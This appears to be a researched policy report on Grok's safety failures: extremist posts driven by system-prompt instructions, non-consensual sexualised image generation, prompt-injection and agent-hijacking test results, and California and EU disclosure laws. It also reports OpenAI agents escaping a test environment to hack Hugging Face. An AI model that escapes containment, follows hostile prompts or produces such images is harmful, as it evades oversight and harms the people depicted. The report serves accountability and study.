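By xAI's account, an update to the code that supplies the X account's instructions went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and they stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI experimented to find which ones mattered and blamed three. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to answer as a human would and keep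 things engaging. These instructions led Grok to go along with users' extremist posts.

xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt that part of the system and published the account's new instructions. On 8 July it had also deleted a line from Grok's published system prompt, only two days old, that encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. Many early reports blamed that line, but xAI's apology blamed the other three. Outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's experiments because they didn't have its code.

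xAI also insisted that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. There is a good reply to this. The three instructions ask for bluntness, mirroring and a human manner, and none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. A model with firm training against hate speech should have become ruder under them without praising Hitler, so the training underneath was probably weak. Musk half conceded the point on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please. SplxAI's finding that Grok 4 had almost no resistance to attack without a system prompt points the same way, although the X account was running an earlier model. A cleaner test would give the same instructions and the same user posts to several developers' models.

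The bad instructions also passed through a process that xAI had supposedly fixed. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, the July update ran overnight and through most of a working day before anyone switched the account off.

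Grok 4 came out the day after the posts and soon had a related fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about those posts and repeated the name. On 15 July, xAI announced a fix, another edit to the system prompt. In November, Grok wrote in a French-language post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

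Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, scored Grok and five models from other developers out of 100 on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Anthropic's Claude came first with 80, DeepSeek's model scored 50 and Grok came last with 21. The scores depend partly on the League's definitions, which are contested, particularly on statements about Zionism. Still, Grok's 59-point gap with Claude a few weeks after the repair suggests that xAI had fixed one account's instructions and left the model largely unchanged.

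The refusal training xAI began later that summer mostly covered requests for help with serious crimes, and xAI didn't present it as a response to the July posts. Those posts came from Grok following a bad system prompt. Grok seems to have become more vulnerable to such prompts since then, judging by Grok 4.20's results under hostile system prompts in xAI's own audit.

### How many images

In the second episode, complaints started after xAI added an "edit image" button to Grok just before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP. The button let users alter any picture on X, and some used it to remove people's clothes without their consent.

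AI Forensics, one of three research groups that tried to measure the scale, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the generated images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of those people appeared to be women, and 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. The 2% is only a rough guide to how many images showed minors, because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages and the group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

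The other two estimates cover the peak. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of those images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The two totals are reasonably consistent, since the second covers two more days and isn't limited to women.

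The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth either way. It also counts sexualised images, and a court might not find all of them illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats it as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, but the sample can't support that claim. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The same report describes pictures of women, and sometimes minors, in revealing bikinis or underwear. Musk's denial covers only nudity, so it doesn't contradict the researchers, and an image of a child can be illegal without nudity.

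### What xAI restricted, and when

xAI took more than two weeks to impose its first limit on the images, whereas in July it had switched off Grok's replies within a day. The restrictions then came in stages.

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Image tools of the Grok account on X for paying subscribers only | X, worldwide |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account | X, worldwide, including subscribers |
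| 14 January | No generating of such images where the law forbids them | By user's location |
| January | No generating or viewing of images of real people in revealing attire | Standalone Grok service |
| By October | No viewing, generating or sharing of pornographic images | Standalone Grok, UK internet addresses |
| By October | No sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots such as "Ani" | UK users |

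The last three rows come from an October update by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The first restriction drew a lot of criticism because it left the tool available to anyone who paid. The UK limits on pornography address children's access to adult material and do little for a woman whose photograph somebody has altered.

### Retests after the January limits

Nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain retested the Grok chatbot by uploading photographs of themselves and one another and asking it to sexualise them. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (News International, 2026) reports that Grok still produced such images when the journalists told it that the subjects hadn't consented. It complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With samples this small, the drop could easily be chance. The Grok account on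 X had by then stopped producing a flood of such images in public, so the January limits had worked better on X than in the chatbot.

Reuters also gave the same or very similar prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, so on this test the safety gap between xAI and the other developers was 67 to 82 percentage points after the fix. This probably overstates the rivals' safety a little, because Wired had reported in December 2025 that people were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in photographs into bikinis. Grok did much more harm in large part because, unlike those chatbots, it posted the results straight to a social network.

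In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. Some of the images might predate the January limits, so the discovery doesn't prove that Grok was still making them. But five months after those limits, xAI still hadn't cleared such images from its site, which is easier than preventing new ones.

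### Investigations in the UK, the EU and US states

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced the new limits, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images but not xAI for a service that made them.

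Two weeks later, Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X, which its researchers would carry out using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The audit was due to run in February and March. The public evidence lacks an independent retest, and this audit could have provided one, but Ofcom's October update gave no results from it.

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), was still marked open on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and dropped, for the time being, its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful material. It had found that unverified accounts could see some pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the flaw immediately, and Ofcom said it was not directly related to the Grok reports. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no finding on the images. It could still fine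 X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

xAI made the UK changes to standalone Grok after talks with Ofcom, even though Ofcom had said it couldn't investigate that service. Informal pressure has so far produced more visible results in Britain than the formal case. A company can also withdraw a concession of this kind more easily than it can escape a legal ruling, which may be why Ofcom says it will keep monitoring the restrictions.

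The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports under the Act, found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. Her argument is persuasive for the Grok account and the edit button, which work inside X, but weaker for the separate app.

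The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December. It has fined X €120 million under the Act, but Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the fine was for breaking transparency rules and that the US government has joined the effort to overturn it. Fines are rare. The German newspaper report inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counted three companies fined in more than a dozen proceedings since the Commission began supervising platforms in April 2023. The Commission defends its record by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties.

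In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. A group of 35 attorneys general then wrote to the company to demand stronger protections. In late April, The Star listed California's inquiry as ongoing, along with those in Canada and Brazil. Vergnolle cites a private lawsuit accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and another private complaint alleging that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". Neither allegation has yet been proven.

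### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and offered its shares to the public a few months later, which required it to disclose risks to investors. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that the filing listed investigations into allegations that Grok had created "nonconsensual explicit images or content representing children in sexualized contexts". MLex, a regulatory news service, quotes a further warning about Grok's "Spicy Mode", which permits more explicit content and which SpaceX was still offering. SpaceX wrote that the mode carries "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and may attract more enforcement.

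Companies list risks broadly in these documents because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk, so the passage isn't an admission. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) overstates this by presenting the images as a fact SpaceX disclosed.

The summary also mentions a litigation reserve of more than $500 million, and Clubic likewise ties over €460 million to Grok. SpaceX's first quarterly report, in August, listed $354 million for losses it considered probable, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That money isn't all for Grok's images, since Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) lists privacy and intellectual property disputes alongside the deepfake cases. Even so, legal costs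 on this scale give xAI a financial reason, absent in July 2025, to tighten its image tools.

### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The image episode also led the EU to ban nudification tools explicitly. EU governments and the European Parliament added the ban to a revision of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, that was already under way. The revision, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

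The EU ban covers sexually explicit or intimate images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three prohibited acts: selling an AI system for the purpose of making such images, selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and using one to make them. The second matters most for xAI because Grok is a general-purpose product. xAI could plausibly say it never intended the images, but under this rule it also has to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

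In March, the European Parliament had favored exempting systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. "Reasonable" sounds like a softer standard, since a company can make a reasonable effort and still fail, though much will depend on how regulators read the word. An image tool that complied with two thirds of requests like those Reuters made would have difficulty meeting either standard.

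National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission had also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it hadn't yet enforced the Digital Services Act. But that Act regulates platforms, while the new ban applies directly to developers of image tools, addressing the gap that Ofcom found in British law.

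### Whether xAI changed how it releases products

The January image restrictions went further than the July repair, which corrected one account's instructions. They changed a whole product, first on X and then, less successfully, in the chatbot. Neither episode led to a visible change in how xAI decides that a product is ready. It launched Grok 4 without a model card the day after the antisemitic posts, and five months later it released an image editor to everyone on X without limits that it added within three weeks.

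Staffing may be part of the reason. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small can respond to a scandal but can hardly test every feature before launch.

The perfect scores on child sexual abuse material in xAI's newer model cards come from tests of language models, so they don't show how an image editor will handle an uploaded photograph. xAI could repeat the Reuters test, using photographs of volunteers, before each release of its image tools and publish the compliance rate. EU regulators will need such a figure anyway to judge whether xAI's safety measures are reasonable.

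## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California and the European Union both regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and their rules took effect between the releases of Grok 4 and Grok 4.6. The rules mostly require developers to document how they manage severe risks and how they tested each model. Neither law sets a maximum rate of harmful answers. xAI rewrote its safety framework twice as legal deadlines approached, so the laws probably affected what it published. After those deadlines, Grok's safeguards improved on some tests and got worse on others.

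### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

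A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a model card. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

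The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A phishing email, an antisemitic post and a photograph altered to undress someone fall outside that definition.

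Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and kept companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

A company violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, but the Act doesn't specify how strict the framework has to be. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to avoid numeric limits, because a company that misses a tough one risks a penalty, and a vague limit contains nothing specific to miss.

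Its supporters see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California trusts developers to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### xAI's limits of August 2025

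xAI had promised numeric limits before any law required a framework. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, the limits were only examples. For a test of practical virology, xAI suggested a limit such as 15%, although the best models already scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. It left the real choice to a later version.

In that version, published on 20 August 2025, the same day as Grok 4's model card, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

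Critics called these limits nearly meaningless. A 50% lying rate is a very lenient limit, and MASK doesn't count evasions or refusals as lies, so a model can pass while rarely telling the truth. The benchmark also measures the wrong thing for xAI's purpose of managing the risk of losing control of a model. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and has to say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that lies there may just be playing its part too eagerly, which reveals little about whether it would deceive its developers to pursue its own goals.

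The one-in-20 limit is more sensible, but xAI didn't say whether it applied under attack. If it covered Grok 4.1's biology filter, the filter would meet the limit on plain requests but exceed it by a wide margin on requests that included a prompt injection.

xAI missed its lying limit almost immediately. The following week it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. In the model card xAI argued that the model was less dangerous than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit itself contained no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the framework, though, xAI had kept the option of releasing a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risk found by a benchmark, so it had left itself a way out.

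### The rewrite for California

xAI (2025) published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. It states that the framework complies with the Act and quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Much of the text comes straight from the August version. A footnote and a page number from the old file even turn up in the middle of a sentence about a biology benchmark.

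The additions closely follow the Act's list of topics. xAI named the standards it consults, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and listed protections for its model weights, such as encryption and access controls. The employees responsible for particular risks now had to carry out periodic audits and watch for critical incidents. xAI added a single sentence on risks from models used inside the company, which is one of the Act's ten topics. It promised that before wide internal use, it would review dangers such as a model evading oversight.

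The periodic audits could matter if xAI carries them out seriously. But xAI left both numeric limits unchanged and continued to rely on its basic refusal policy to stop Grok from helping with cyberattacks, reasoning that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional.

### The limits disappear

xAI replaced that framework six months later, effective 30 June 2026. The new one from xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of an EU code of practice and doesn't mention SB 53.

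| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | under 1 in 20 | under 1 in 20 | no figure |
| Lying rate on MASK | under 1 in 2 | under 1 in 2 | no figure |
| Benchmarks named | yes | yes | no |
| Scale of catastrophic harm | over 100 deaths or $1 billion | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | no figure |
| Hacking ability | below a human professional | below a human professional | frontier models can meaningfully help attackers |
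| Section on outside review | yes | yes | no |
| Release if benefits outweigh a benchmark's warning | possible | possible | only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |

Some of these changes are improvements. xAI committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year, admitted that frontier models can help attackers, and dropped the passage that let expected benefits outweigh a bad result. It also added large-scale manipulation to the risks it assesses. But xAI now refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without publishing them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular Grok model met them.

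xAI gave no reason for removing the limits. The incentive built into SB 53 is one possible explanation, since a missed limit could now lead to a penalty. The switch to the EU's format is another, because it required rewriting most of the document anyway. SpaceX, xAI's owner, had listed both laws among the regulatory risks to xAI in its May share filing, as MLex reported, so its lawyers were certainly thinking about them.

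Developers other than xAI also have vague frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numeric thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

### The European duties and the code of practice

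Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Mandatory adversarial testing comes closer to a safeguard than anything in SB 53, although the AI Act sets no pass mark.

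Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, the safety chapter requires developers to create and follow a safety framework, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

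xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Mistral, the French developer, signed all three chapters and Meta publicly refused to sign any. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other big Chinese developers weren't on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they must prove their compliance some other way. xAI's partial signature is awkward for any simple ranking, because the company that did worst in several tests of its models accepted safety commitments that Meta turned down.

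Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes or a withdrawal from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. That extra year covers R1 and the original Grok 4, but not DeepSeek's V4 Pro or Grok 4.6.

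### A training summary that names almost nothing

xAI published one of the documents the EU requires on 12 August 2026, the day it launched Grok 4.6. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, it filled in the Commission's template. It ticked the largest size band for text (more than 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process), images, audio and video. It gave the address of a representative in Tallinn, named its web crawler, and disclosed that it had trained on users' conversations, X posts and material generated by Grok 4.3.

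The template also has a space for large public datasets, where xAI wrote only that the material came from publicly available internet sources. Under the most relevant crawled domains, it listed broad categories, such as educational and government sites, and named only one site, X. It answered "not applicable" to the request for a list of known private datasets. A novelist or newspaper would learn almost nothing from these answers about whether xAI had used their work.

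Still, xAI disclosed more in the summary than it had before. In December 2025, the *xAI Transparency Report*, a scorecard from the Stanford research centre CRFM, gave the company no points on any of its 20 questions about training data. It found no information about how xAI acquired its data, which the EU summary now describes in outline. The law led xAI to disclose something, but in terms so general that outsiders can check very little. A training summary also does not directly show whether Grok refuses dangerous requests.

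### How far the laws reach DeepSeek

SB 53 probably doesn't cover DeepSeek's early models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time to train V3. Even if every chip had run at top speed, that would be roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. V4 Pro is far more capable and may have needed much more computation, so it is less certain whether the law covers it.

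Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily expose DeepSeek to a penalty, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. DeepSeek is a private company, and public records don't show that it earns $500 million a year. California would also have trouble collecting money from a firm based in Hangzhou.

California's legislators knowingly left such companies out. They wrote in the Act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require additional legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the evidence better than one based on computation, since CAISI found that DeepSeek was only about eight months behind the American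 frontier.

The EU's law has a wider scope on paper, because it applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers that release models under free and open licences are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. V3 was probably under the EU's computing threshold, because chips rarely run near top speed, but V4 Pro may be over it. In that case, DeepSeek would have to run adversarial tests and reduce the risks they revealed. The Commission could order it to stop offering V4 Pro in Europe, though that wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

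### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's biggest AI case so far is against OpenAI, which has some of the best-scoring safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

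California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

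The choice of older laws makes sense because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused any of these. SB 53 may still play some part in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes.

xAI faced no publicly reported case under SB 53 by December 2026, although the attorney general would have something to ask it about. The model card for Grok 4.5 appeared five days after the public launch, whereas the Act requires the report by the time of release. The June framework also dropped its numeric limits without the justification the Act requires for a material change. xAI may have published the missing information separately, which would answer both points. If it didn't, and a court treated these as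 two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, under 1% of the $354 million that SpaceX set aside for probable litigation losses.

By December, the European Commission had held enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. Its separate case against X over Grok's images had been open for ten months without a decision, so a quick ruling on xAI's paperwork would be surprising.

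### Grok's safeguards after the legal dates

Grok 4.1 was the last main Grok release before SB 53 took effect, and xAI published the model card for Grok 4.20 three months after the law took effect. Between the two releases, Grok got better at refusing harmful requests in chat, but as an agent it became much easier to hijack and more likely to carry out openly malicious tasks.

xAI disclosed these bad results, as a transparency law is supposed to encourage, and the law did nothing further about them. The short paragraph in which xAI mentioned its unnamed outside evaluators may well be enough for SB 53, which asks only for a summary of how far such evaluators were involved.

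Grok 4.6, released ten days after the Commission gained its powers, complied with none of xAI's test requests about biological and chemical weapons, which are subjects the laws emphasise. Grok 4.5 had complied with a few in July. This is the best evidence that legal pressure might have improved a safeguard, since companies usually prepare for a deadline before it arrives. However, xAI wrote those requests itself, and Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on the public StrongREJECT test.

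xAI left its hijacking test out of its latest model cards, although it wrote in its June framework that it continually evaluates Grok's resistance to prompt injection. Neither law prevented the omission. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes under its framework, but it doesn't require the company to repeat a particular test from one release to the next.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that wasn't among the code's original signatories, made the steepest improvement of any lagging developer, with no obvious effect from either law. Its Kimi models became far harder to jailbreak between K2 and K2.5. Commercial customers, Chinese regulation or better training methods could all have contributed, and any of them could also have influenced xAI.

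California could make its law more useful without setting a refusal rate. It could require each new model card to repeat the previous card's safeguard tests or explain why any were dropped. Under that rule, xAI would have had to publish a new hijacking figure in July or explain why it had stopped.

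## Company practices in successive editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The index gives the best-known developers letter grades for their safety practices. The grades show no sign that the lagging companies are catching up. Between the two most recent editions, the gap between the top three companies and five others grew from 1.28 to 1.48 grade points, and xAI and DeepSeek account for nearly all of the increase.

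### How the institute grades companies

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safety incidents, watermarking, military use |
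| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company's published rules identify and treat severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

Most of the evidence is public, such as model cards, policy documents and press reports. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. It then gave all the evidence to seven outside experts, mostly professors of computer science and specialists in AI governance, who graded each company by letter in the domains they knew best. The institute told them to judge against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and let them decide how much weight to give each indicator.

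The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, so each domain makes up a sixth of the total regardless of how many indicators it has.

Very little of a company's overall score depends on how its models behave. Only the current-harms domain covers model behavior directly, and four of that domain's nine indicators are benchmark results. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall score (4/9 of 1/6). Nearly everything else concerns what a company does, promises and discloses. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

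A company can score well for its conduct even if its models are easy to jailbreak. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), OpenAI came third of six companies, although reviewers found its models particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. The institute had no jailbreak data for xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

### Scores since December 2024

The first edition graded six companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July 2025, added DeepSeek. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), from December, added Alibaba Cloud, and the July 2026 edition added Mistral. Higher scores are better.

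| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
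| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

No winter 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index had appeared by 4 December 2026. In mid-November, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the July edition as the newest. Both earlier winter editions came out in the first half of December.

The index's numerical scores are a better guide to change than its letter grades. Between the last two editions, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points and its grade dropped from C+ to C, while Alibaba's score fell by 0.11 and its grade stayed at D-. No company has yet received a grade above C+.

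### The distance between the top three and the rest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition. Five other companies appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions: Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Mistral has only one score, so it can't be part of the comparison. Including it would have widened the July 2026 gap by 0.08 without any change in company behaviour.

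In December 2025:

- top three: (2.67 + 2.31 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 2.353
- other five: (1.17 + 1.12 + 1.10 + 1.02 + 0.98) ÷ 5 = 1.078
- gap: 2.353 − 1.078 = 1.275

In July 2026:

- top three: (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01) ÷ 3 = 2.317
- other five: (1.32 + 0.88 + 0.87 + 0.65 + 0.47) ÷ 5 = 0.838
- gap: 2.317 − 0.838 = 1.479

The gap widened by 0.20 points, or about a sixth, because the other five companies' average fell by 0.24 while the leaders' average fell by 0.04.

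The same calculation for earlier editions must use fewer companies. The next table shows the gap between the top three companies and several groups of lagging companies.

| Lagging companies compared | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | – | – | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Meta, Z.ai, xAI | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Meta, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek | – | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
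| Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba | – | – | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Meta, Z.ai and xAI have appeared in all four editions and have fallen further behind the leaders with each new one. Most of the gap's growth came in the first half of 2025, when the leaders' average rose by half a point. Since the first edition, the leaders have gained 0.65 points, while these three companies have gained 0.11.

Adding DeepSeek to the comparison changes the middle of the trend. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, said in the headline that the top performers were widening the gap. By the index's own scores, however, their gap to the four lagging companies that appear in both 2025 editions had narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25.

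In the last two editions, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba trailed the leaders by almost the same average margin. Meta gained 0.22 points, while Z.ai lost 0.24 and Alibaba lost 0.11, so the three companies' average fell by 0.04, the same as the leaders' average. Nearly all of the recent widening of the overall gap therefore comes from xAI, which lost 0.52 points, and DeepSeek, which lost 0.55.

### Why Meta rose

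Meta is the only lagging company to have improved in every edition. In December 2024 it came last with an F, and reviewers criticised it for publishing the weights of its best models. By July 2026 it was fourth with a D+.

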